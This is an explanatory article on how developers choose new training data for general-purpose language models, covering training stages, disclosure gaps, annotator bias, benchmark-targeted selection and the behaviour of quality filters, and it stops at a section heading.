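# Choosing New Training Data for a General-Purpose AI Model, and the Biases of Human Annotators

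## What training data is made of and why choosing more is hard

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from examples. Developers call the full set of examples the corpus, and they assemble it from sources such as a web crawl, a set of scientific papers or the output of one annotation project. A general-purpose model has to write code, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, often in several languages, so its corpus needs useful examples for each of these capabilities. To improve the next model at some of them, developers usually add data. They have to decide separately which capability to improve, which source to use and how much of it to take, and they have no accepted theory for making any of these decisions.

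### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages that use different data. In pretraining, the longest stage, they pass trillions of tokens through the model. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training, the last stage, turns it into an assistant using far less data, which is also much more specific. Midtraining comes between the two, usually as a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected mixture of data while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls to zero.

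*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model family whose data and code are public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, with a new collection of academic PDFs. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of that, chosen to improve code, maths and question answering. The model then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to learn to handle long documents. In post-training, it first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on tasks where good answers earned a reward.

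The boundaries between training stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, normally with less data than pretraining and more than posttraining. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list maths, coding, reasoning and long context as its usual targets. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, gave a model of 3 billion parameters a second stage of 2 trillion tokens for much the same purpose, twenty times the size of Olmo's midtraining. General web text made up 68% of their mixture at the start of training and 10% when the second stage began. Question-and-answer data rose from nothing to 30% over the same period, and then to 70%. Adding a source can therefore mean giving it a small share of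 a huge early mixture or a large share of a much smaller late one.

### Where the data comes from, and how much developers disclose

Developers get data in six main ways: they take existing public datasets, crawl the web, reuse what people type into their products, license material from its owners, pay people to write or annotate, or generate text with another model. One project may combine several of these. For example, when people compare answers that a model wrote, the data is partly human and partly synthetic. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of AI companies' disclosures, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe that public web data is approaching saturation. That makes the remaining routes more important, and they are harder for outsiders to see.

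A developer considering a new data source usually cannot find out what others used or how much. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open model releases against 24 requirements from the Transparency Index, looking only at pretraining. The average release met 8.9 of them. Releases with downloadable weights but little access to data or training code averaged 5.2, while fully open releases averaged 16.1, a gap that partly follows from how the two groups are defined.

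| What the documentation had to disclose | Open weights (27 releases) | Fully open (14 releases) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets used | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of each domain | 0 | 3 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all developers report the size of their training data, but size is almost useless for deciding what to add. Disclosure does not improve with each release either. Across 24 pairs of successive models, disclosure scores fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's report on Llama 1 named seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its report on Llama 3.1 instead gave four broad categories: half general knowledge, a quarter maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. That split earned no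 credit for domain shares, so a zero in the table can mean that a report disclosed some information but not enough to score.

Islam and Zaman also left out the index's requirements on paid human work and synthetic text. The companies that Wan and colleagues scored, including closed ones, did badly on data in general. Thirteen companies averaged 31% on disclosing how they acquire data, a category that does include the instructions, pay and location of human workers. They averaged 15% on disclosing what the data contains, and eight of them scored zero. IBM scored 100% on both, which makes it hard to argue that disclosure is impossible. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one reason companies withhold this information.

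The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026. By the start of enforcement there were 39, many of them very hard to find, and 20 were still missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that both the EU law and a similar Californian one leave the standards and rationales behind datasets hidden. For anyone trying to learn from other developers' choices, this is a worse gap than the missing summaries, because a list of sources doesn't show what the developer turned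 down or why.

### What annotators produce, and two ways they err

The people who write or label data are called annotators, and their work takes four common forms. A demonstration is a complete example, such as a model answer to a customer's question. A label puts an existing item in a category, such as "abusive" for a message or "Portuguese" for a paragraph. In a preference comparison, the annotator sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the best. A reward model trained on many such choices can then score new answers during training. A grade rates a single answer on a scale or against a checklist. Labels and grades also serve as the answer key in tests, so a mistake in them can distort a model's test results as well as its training.

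Models now do some of the labelling. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash count the false factual claims and invalid reasoning steps in documents.

Annotators make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether they make the same ones. At a village cake competition, one judge may be tired by the last entry, another may misread the score sheet, and a third may get the burnt edge of a good sponge. These errors are random. They push some scores up and others down, and with enough judges they largely cancel out. But if all the judges like very sweet cakes and give each one an extra point, its average score will be a point too high, even after adding a hundred more judges with the same taste.

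Each judge's score is *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the cake's real quality, *b* is the lean that the judges share and *e* is the judge's own error. Averaging over *n* judges reduces the typical size of the error from *σ*, its size for a single judge, to *σ*/√*n*. If *σ* is 2 points, four judges bring it down to 1 point and a hundred to 0.2. The shared lean *b* stays the same however large *n* is, and only different judges or a different instruction about what to reward can change it.

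Shared bias is also hard to notice because the usual check is whether annotators agree, and people with the same bias agree closely. For the disclosure scores above, two members of the index team scored each company independently and matched on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. That is good evidence against careless slips but very little evidence against a shared misreading of the rules. Islam and Zaman did not calculate an agreement rate because their second reviewer could see the first set of decisions and could have adopted its errors.

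### How developers measure the effect of data

To say that one corpus is better than another, developers need a number, and three are in common use. The most basic is loss. Developers take text that they kept out of training and record the probability the model gives to each token that actually occurs. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

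A model's loss on a token is close to zero if it confidently predicted that token and large if it confidently predicted a different one. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a token it gave a probability of one eighth has a loss of 3 bits.

Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are hard to compare. Bits-per-byte avoids this problem by dividing a model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, by the text's length in bytes. A lower score is better. For example, a model with a total loss of 800 bits on a 1,000-byte passage scores 0.8.

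Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly, is closer than loss to what users care about, but it is less sensitive. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models can score no better than chance on some tasks, and that noise can hide the differences between them. Loss still changes when accuracy does not, which makes it attractive for experiments that use little compute.

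The measures can give conflicting results for the same data. Meng and colleagues compared ways of picking about 2.6% of a large web corpus called ClimbMix. In models of 286 million parameters, RegMix, a method that sets the share of each topic, gave worse bits-per-byte than a random pick (0.853 against 0.848) but scored higher on a set of 22 benchmarks (0.151 against 0.140). Both gaps were well outside the variation between repeated runs. At 537 million parameters, the benchmark advantage disappeared. Loss depends on the text chosen to measure it, and the held-out text here also came from ClimbMix. This may partly explain the conflict, because it favours a random sample of ClimbMix.

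### The comparison that nobody can afford

Training the full model on each candidate corpus and keeping the best would be too expensive. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, and that figure mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already chosen. Everything before post-training took 47 of those days, so testing ten candidate corpora this way would occupy the same processors for about 470 days. A developer could easily have more than ten candidates, since including or leaving out each of ten sources gives 1,024 combinations, even before varying how much of each to use. Olmo 3 is also a modest model by the standards of the largest companies.

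So a developer trains one large model on one corpus, and can't tell from the result whether the rejected sources would have made the model better or worse. Smaller trials give partial evidence, but it tends to stay private. Qin and colleagues complain that companies that release their models' weights generally withhold their design reasons and negative results.

A deeper difficulty is that a source has no fixed value. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write the value of a change to the data as Δ*f*(*a* | *θ*, *w*, *B*). This is the change in some measure *f* that follows from the action *a*, given the model's current parameters *θ*, the mixture *w* and the remaining training budget *B*. If any of these changes, the value may change too. Algebra exercises could be wasted on a model that cannot yet do arithmetic, valuable a little later,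 and redundant once it has mastered algebra. Removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing the whole mixture are also different actions, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

Matlin and colleagues' position paper contains no new experiments, but it describes one in which whole documents were the wrong unit to remove. Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced a small model's toxic output to the training documents that seemed most responsible. Deleting the top 10% of those documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but seriously damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Suppressing particular tokens, about 2% of the total, while leaving the documents in place did work.

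### Weak theory and weak intuition

Researchers who choose training data say they have little to guide them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, write that there is "little theoretical guidance or human intuition" for deciding how to filter text, how strictly to remove duplicates or how to balance sources. Developers instead train small stand-in models, known as proxy models, and rely on the results. Qin and colleagues, who trained a model from scratch and ran more than 200 controlled comparisons, say that the field "lacks systematic methodology" for processing data. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, had already warned that more data is not always better, and criticised the habit of applying one loose idea of "high-quality" to every domain.

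Wang, Qin and their colleagues each propose a remedy, so they have some reason to stress the problem, but the experiments of Meng and colleagues support the same conclusion. At their largest scale, 1.3 billion parameters, they tested three human-designed selection methods: a classifier that looks for text resembling good explanations, a filter based on how predictable a document is, and the topic-weighting method. All three did worse than random selection on bits-per-byte and had lower average benchmark scores, though for topic weighting the benchmark gap was within the noise. ClimbMix is a hard test for any method because its makers had already filtered and reweighted it, so the easy gains were probably gone. Most developers who want to improve an already decent corpus face the same difficulty.

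## Choosing which capabilities and domains to add data for

A developer first decides what the next model should do better. A training run has a fixed number of tokens, so each token of chemistry replaces a token of something else, such as contract law or Portuguese, and the model can end up much weaker in the subjects that lose data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes models trained on web pages resembling the questions in a single benchmark. The model trained on pages matched to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, scored 72.2% on WinoGrande but only 27.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects where guessing yields 25%. Using pages matched to MMLU instead raised the MMLU score to 53.0% and lowered the WinoGrande score by only 2.5 points.

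Developers can choose targets by looking for gaps in benchmark scores, reading logs of what users ask, weighing tasks by their economic value, or checking how well the corpus covers topics and languages. Each method can produce a short list, like the five capabilities that Olmo 3's developers chose for midtraining, but the lists tend to differ.

### Dividing a corpus so that gaps show

A developer has to sort a corpus to see what it lacks. Early pretraining corpora combined named sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, which gave them a rough structure. Many newer ones come from a single enormous web crawl, with no summary of its contents. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, a system that gives every page a topic (its subject) and a format (its style and purpose). A page on how to build a bookshelf, for example, would have the topic Home & Hobbies and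 the format Tutorial.

Wettig and colleagues drew up the categories by reviewing existing web directories, writing draft definitions and having a large language model sort sample pages. They then revised the definitions that the model had trouble applying. For instance, they merged comment sections and discussion forums because the model often could not confidently distinguish them. They settled on 24 topics and 24 formats, which make 576 possible pairs. Sorting everything with the large model would have cost too much, so they trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels and ran those on 200 billion tokens.

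A cheaper option is to let an algorithm group pages with similar text. Wettig and colleagues found that these groups mostly followed topic. The groups' overlap with topics was 0.46, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), while their overlap with formats was only 0.13. A developer who relied on automatic grouping could easily miss a shortage of a particular format, such as tutorials.

Sorting shows how much of the corpus each category fills, but a small category doesn't necessarily need more data. To find out which categories to enlarge, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for a given test. The predicted mixture for MMLU had far more Science & Technology and more academic writing. The one for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, had more Home & Hobbies, more Fashion & Beauty and many more tutorials.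 Wettig and colleagues conclude that the "quality" of data depends on the developer's intended task.

Checking coverage can reveal a neglected area that no benchmark tests, but only if the categories separate that area from others. WebOrganizer places maths inside Science & Technology and groups farming with mining and manufacturing, so a shortage of maths or farming text would not show up. It also doesn't sort by language. Counting pages in each language is fairly simple, but a developer still has to decide what the shares should be. Basing them on the number of speakers, the company's current users or the amount of text available would produce very different corpora.

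### Finding what a model gets wrong

Benchmark scores are more direct evidence of a weakness, but a single score is usually too broad to show which data to add. On MATH, a set of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required trigonometry to analyse shapes. A developer who saw only the overall score might buy general maths data and spend much of the money on skills the model already had.

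*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for a model's weak spots. A language model describes the skill that each test question requires. An algorithm groups similar descriptions, then splits each group into smaller ones until it reaches single questions. In the resulting tree, algebra might sit above abstract algebra. The program calculates the model's accuracy at each branch and tests whether it is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a weak branch only if all of that branch's larger sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise, a developer might collect data on all of algebra when the model is weak only in abstract algebra.

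Zeng and colleagues then had a language model write new problems for the weaknesses they had found in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the model further (fine-tuned it) on this small dataset. Its MATH score rose 2.5 times as much as with an equal number of general maths problems. Targeted data also gave better results on a data-science coding benchmark. In both cases the test questions came from the same benchmark as the questions that had revealed the weaknesses, so this is close to the easiest case for the method.

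Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, looked for weaknesses using checklists that experts had written for grading answers in finance and law. A checklist item such as "cites the controlling statute" shows which part of an answer was wrong, while EvalTree shows only which kind of question the model got wrong. They generated up to 1,000 training examples per model from the weak items. For a harder test, they evaluated four small models on 13 other benchmarks with different question formats. Their method had the best average score in seven of the eight combinations of model and field. It beat untargeted data from the same field in all eight, by 0.3 to 8.4 points, while EvalTree did worse than untargeted data in three.

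Despite these averages, training on CRAFT's data sometimes gave worse results. On a benchmark of questions about company filings, one model scored 12.7% after training on CRAFT's data and 21.8% after training on untargeted data. Gupta and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data. Their results compare models trained on the three kinds of data with each other, but not with the models before fine-tuning, so they don't show that any of the data improved the models. The margins of error reflect only variation between repeated answers from the same trained model, and results could vary more if the training were repeated.

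A low score can also have nothing to do with data. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese company Baidu whose score on a set of reasoning tests fell by 47% after further pretraining. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by the form of answer required and noticed that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. A training setting had stopped it from learning when to end a text. Correcting that setting, with the same data, raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4, which was higher than before the further pretraining.

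In another case, the same procedure did identify data to add. Li and colleagues broke competition maths problems down into the operations they required and selected training examples for the combinations the model handled worst, such as keeping track of constraints while counting. After training, the model solved 26.7% of 2026 competition problems at least once in 128 attempts. This is a generous measure, since 127 of the attempts can be wrong, but by the same measure the model had previously solved none.

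Developers can also start from a goal and inspect the data before training. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks a goal into smaller ones and checks whether a dataset covers them. On a financial summarising task, filtering the data this way raised an AI judge's average grade from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, and adding synthetic examples written for the goals raised it to 4.20.

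Finding more of a model's weaknesses does not make it easier to choose which ones to add data for. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that recovered 42 of the 43 gaps an earlier method had found and added 73 more categories. A developer with 115 weak categories and only enough money to add data for five still needs a way to rank them.

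### Selecting pretraining text that resembles benchmarks

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples is a small intervention. Benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, applies the same idea to pretraining, where it has to choose among billions of web pages. It works in three steps:

1. A program takes a sample of 10 million web pages, less than 0.1% of the pool, along with thousands of benchmark questions. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar content.
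2. For each benchmark question, the program ranks all the sampled pages by similarity. A page's score depends on its best rank for any question.
3. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the top 10% of sampled pages from the rest, then scores the entire pool. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, by default 10% of all tokens.

If *r*ᵢⱼ is the rank of page *j* for question *i*, the page's score is

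*S*ⱼ = maxᵢ *v*(*r*ᵢⱼ)

where *v* gives a higher value to a better rank. A page about sailing knots can therefore qualify by closely matching one question, even if it has nothing to do with the other 14,000. This turned out to be important. When the score rewarded average relevance across all questions instead, the trained model's average benchmark score fell from 62.2 to 58.2.

Researchers tested BETR by training more than 500 models, with compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The main comparison was with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter that selects pages resembling plain-language Reddit explanations and model-written answers. Models trained on BETR's selection matched the DCLM-Baseline models with about 48% of the compute, a compute multiplier of 2.1. The multiplier was 1.8 on one pool of web pages and 2.5 on another. Compared with unfiltered data, it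 was 4.7 on both.

Filtering improved results on some tests far more than on others. Compared with no filtering, the multiplier on the second pool was 10.4 for easy school science questions and 1.8 for WinoGrande. A likely reason is that scientific facts are concentrated in particular documents, which a filter can find, while the common sense that WinoGrande requires is spread thinly across ordinary text.

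Larger models did better with less aggressive filtering. Keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best below about 10²¹ FLOPs, 10% worked best around 10²², and the fitted curves favoured 30% beyond 10²³. The best percentage to keep, *F*, roughly followed

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

where *C* is the number of FLOPs, so ten times the compute raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. A small model apparently has to concentrate on the most relevant pages, while a large one can learn from a noisier and more varied selection.

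The formula assumes that model size and training length grow together in the most efficient proportion. For a model of fixed size that trains for longer, the shift towards lighter filtering was much more gradual. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of text. The top 10% of the second pool contains only 630 billion tokens, while large commercial models train on more than 15 trillion. All the data was English, and nobody checked whether the gains survive post-training.

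### Whether this only teaches the test

A developer who chooses data to raise benchmark scores may get a model that is good only at benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a student for a college entrance exam. The research group Epoch AI, where all three work, also tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Training to the test could explain this, but so could another problem that Hong and colleagues mention, which is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade.

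The simplest form of the objection is that test questions leak into the training data. BETR takes its targets from the benchmarks' training questions, and on one pool its developers also removed pages that shared long runs of words with test questions. Skipping this removal changed the average score by only 0.2 points, so leaks of that kind explain little of the gain, though word matching misses rephrased questions.

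It is more worrying if the model really learns what the benchmarks require and loses other abilities. To test this, BETR's developers split their benchmarks into a group of ten standard ones, called Core, and 39 others, called Noncore. They selected data to suit one group and tested the models on both. These are the average scores of models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first pool:

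| Data selection | Core (10 benchmarks) | Noncore (39 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the ten Core benchmarks produced the best score on Core and the worst on everything else, as critics would expect. Targeting the 39 other benchmarks was much safer, since the model still slightly beat DCLM-Baseline on the Core benchmarks. Variety seems to have helped. Going from one target benchmark to five did not improve scores on untargeted tasks, but adding more after that reliably did. The critics' objection is therefore strong when the list of targets is short, but considerably weaker when it is long and varied.

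Choosing pages that resemble a respected source was less dependable. In smaller runs, targeting pages similar to those on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave a Core score of 52.3, compared with 56.0 for no targeting and 60.9 for targeting the 39 benchmarks. But none of the Core tests involves programming, so this comparison understates the value of code.

WebOrganizer's results also suggest that choosing data to improve some tasks can improve others. Wettig and colleagues optimised the topics and formats of training data for MMLU and HellaSwag, then tested models with 1 billion parameters on those two benchmarks and seven others. Scores improved on six of the seven, and the score for easy school science rose by 7.5 points, more than the score for either target. The average over all nine rose from 51.6 to 54.6. But these results can't rule out losses in abilities that no benchmark measures.

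Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Most of the benchmark tasks belonged to computing and maths, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most tasks in both fields are digital. Wang and colleagues say this is because benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check.

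Estimates of how much is missing vary. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found public benchmarks for only 24 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities. Wang and colleagues found at least one task for about 85% of the 41, but a single task is very weak evidence that an activity is well covered.

### Following what users ask

Usage logs avoid the benchmark makers' preferences because they record what people want help with. OpenAI's *Work at the frontier* classifies a sample of work-related ChatGPT messages, which Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) puts at more than 800,000. Generic tasks such as writing emails and scheduling meetings made up 61.5% of the messages. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and the remaining 17% or so concerned tasks that usually belong to other occupations. A developer who guessed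 what accountants need from a list of accounting tasks would miss most of what accountants ask for.

How often users make a request is a poor guide to where a model needs help, though. If developers added data in proportion to these messages, most of it would cover emails and scheduling, which models may already handle well. Users also have little reason to keep asking for something that fails, so the logs may contain few examples of the worst weaknesses. Combining logs with scores can solve part of this problem. Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and found the types of request on which one model's answers were judged worse than another's.

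Users' preferences can also conflict with what a developer wants to build. In Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, Zeng and colleagues found a group of requests on which two small, weak models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the evaluation, but it is a flaw only if the developer thinks the model should have refused, and votes can't determine whether it should have.

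### Weighing tasks by economic value

Usage can lag years behind what a technology makes possible, as it did with electricity and computers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) therefore used economic statistics instead of usage data to choose which occupations to cover in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks were digital, counting important and frequent tasks more heavily. This gave 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

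The occupations in the GDPval test can also serve as targets for new data, and OpenAI has reportedly collected training data in a similar way. According to Digital Today, Business Insider reported in April 2026 that 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers were writing tasks for ChatGPT's training, occupation by occupation, in fields such as livestock farming and flying commercial aircraft. They earned at least $50 an hour, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*.

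An occupation list makes a developer consider work that nobody has turned into a benchmark, but it also leaves gaps. GDPval excludes manual work, tasks that require talking to other people, and anything that depends on proprietary software or unwritten knowledge. Its tasks also come with full instructions, whereas real workers often have to find out what the task is. Later projects fill some of these gaps. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds tasks from 36 more occupations, with a median length of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for GDPval's public tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses complete projects from the freelance market, and the fact that somebody paid for them is evidence of their value.

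Choosing total wages as the measure gives more weight to higher-paid workers and none to unpaid work, such as caring for a relative. An occupation with a million workers on $40,000 a year counts the same as one with 200,000 workers on $200,000, although improving the first could help five times as many people.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reject GDP shares for a different reason. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the most capable models. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, and excludes government, real estate and insurance. In a later article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval, among other benchmarks, for following GDP or O\*NET.

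Sales figures will eventually show whether Kan and colleagues are right about revenue, but not whether revenue was the right goal. A public agency building an assistant for its citizens, for example, might start with the government work that GDPx omits. Experiments can measure how much a billion tokens of court rulings improve legal answers and how much a billion tokens of nursing manuals improve nursing answers, but developers still have to decide how many points in law are worth a point in nursing. Developers who report an average across benchmarks have already made that decision, usually by weighting every benchmark equally.

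## Judging a candidate source before training on it

Suppose a developer wants its next model to give better legal answers. It could license a publisher's archive of law journals, download a public collection of court rulings, or reconsider the legal pages that its last filter rejected. Training on each source would give the clearest evidence, but even a microanneal, a short run that tests a single source, takes time and computing power. Developers can learn a fair amount with less of both by reading samples, scoring the text with small models, measuring how far it is from what they need, and looking up published results. These checks are much more reliable for identifying bad sources than for ranking decent ones.

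### Reading a sample

Reading a few hundred documents can expose faults that an automatic score may miss, such as scanned pages with jumbled columns or an archive that repeats the same notice thousands of times. Readers find it harder to tell which of two clean sources would train the better model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested readers' judgement in *DataComp-LM*, as part of a larger project that varied the data while keeping the model and training method fixed.

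Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labeled 499 web pages as good or bad for training a language model. The pages had already passed basic cleaning rules, and three people read each one. Their instructions asked them to consider the tests the model would face, everyday requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and harmful content. The instructions included a recipe for five-spice noodles as an example of a good page and the dial-in details for a prayer line as an example of a bad one. All three readers agreed on 281 pages. If they had chosen labels by tossing coins, they would have agreed on about 125.

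Li and colleagues then measured how well a range of automatic filters agreed with the readers. Agreement was the chance that a filter gave a higher score to a page the readers called good than to one they called bad, so guessing would give 50%. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the pages each filter kept and measured its average test score. They found no clear relationship between agreement and test score. AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a page would be helpful, agreed with the readers about 82% of the time, but the model trained on its pages scored only about 28.5, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on pages chosen by several simple classifiers, which look only at words and short phrases, scored above 31. The best and worst of these classifiers both agreed with the readers about 73% of the time.

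This is good evidence against choosing a filter because people like its selections, but much weaker evidence against expert intuition in general. The readers were experts in AI, and no lawyers were asked to judge legal text or doctors to judge medical text. They judged pages one at a time for general usefulness, so they couldn't notice whether a source was repetitive or filled a gap. The agreement measure also covers the whole ranking, while the filters kept only about the top 15% of pages, so a filter could disagree with readers about mediocre pages and still agree about the best ones. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of documents, but they left that for later research.

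Human labels were more useful in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people graded 511 documents for educational value from 0 to 5, again with three grades per document. They attended a training session first, because some people in a pilot had misunderstood the written instructions. Ali and colleagues used the grades to decide which language models to trust as judges. The best three models then graded millions of documents in 35 languages, and the researchers trained small classifiers to reproduce the models' grades.

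The resulting filter beat the hand-written rules behind FineWeb2, a large multilingual corpus. At one setting it kept 4.8% more text than the rules, and models with 2 billion parameters scored 4.3% higher on average across 13 languages. At a stricter setting it kept 15.8% less text, and scores were 6.7% higher. But hand-written rules are a fairly weak baseline, and Ali and colleagues did not check whether judges that agreed less with people would have selected worse data. Their success is therefore compatible with the DataComp-LM result.

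### What quality filters select

Nobody can read a trillion tokens, so developers train classifiers to grade documents, then keep only the ones with high grades. Some classifiers learn to tell a small set of trusted texts from random web pages. Others learn to reproduce grades, usually for educational value, that a large language model gave a sample of pages.

The choice of trusted texts matters a great deal, and an obvious choice such as Wikipedia can be a poor one. In the DataComp-LM experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, a classifier that used Wikipedia as its model of good writing led to an average score of 35.7. A corpus cleaned only by rules scored 36.9, so filtering towards Wikipedia was apparently worse than using no classifier. The DCLM-Baseline classifier, which instead uses Reddit explanations and answers to instructions, led to a score of 41.0.

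Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why these classifiers do not simply find text that resembles the trusted set. An ideal classifier gives document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_trusted(*x*) / (*p*_trusted(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is in the trusted set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio between them. Suppose one kind of page makes up 20% of the trusted texts and 10% of the web, while another makes up 5% of the trusted texts and 0.5% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the classifier ranks the second kind higher, although the trusted set contains four times as much of the first. In practice, it selects text that is unlike the ordinary web.

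In experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering usually improved answers to easy school science questions. But with most trusted sets, very strict filtering made the model worse at predicting the trusted texts. Nait Saada and colleagues also built a very large trusted set from the top 20% of a web crawl. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%, while one trained on the 1% of the crawl that a new classifier ranked highest against it scored 53.8%. They conclude that a small excellent source is generally more useful for training a filter than for training the model. However, their large trusted set was filtered web text, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether to buy more of a carefully edited source.

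They also propose a test of whether one dataset is really cleaner than another. Train one model on the clean data and another on the dirty data, then measure both on dirty data. The clean data passes if

loss(clean-trained model, dirty text) ≤ loss(dirty-trained model, dirty text)

To test this, the researchers made datasets with scrambled tokens in different shares of the documents. Datasets with less scrambling mostly passed against those with more, except for completely unscrambled text. Text with high classifier scores did not reliably pass against text with lower ones. The "quality" that the classifier measures therefore seems to depend more on style and subject than on how easily a model can learn from the text.

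Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages like Wikipedia articles while keeping the information the same. They then ran three well-known educational classifiers on both versions. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 out of 5, and roughly 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted at the usual cut-off of 3. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas, but some areas scored far higher than others even before the rewriting, so a fixed cut-off leaves too little text from the lower-scoring areas in the corpus.

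A rewritten page might be better training material, since a tidy article is easier to follow than a cluttered web page. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz can't rule this out because they trained no language models. But they found that part of the problem comes from the grades that the classifiers learn from. On 100 documents, master's students using the same instructions as the language model gave grades averaging 0.77 points lower. The gap could be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

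These biases matter when a developer uses a general filter to judge a specialised source. Court transcripts, farming forums and repair manuals may score badly because they don't read like textbooks. It would be fairer to compare the source with other text of the same kind, or to use a classifier trained on examples of the capability the developer wants.

### Why stricter filtering can lower performance

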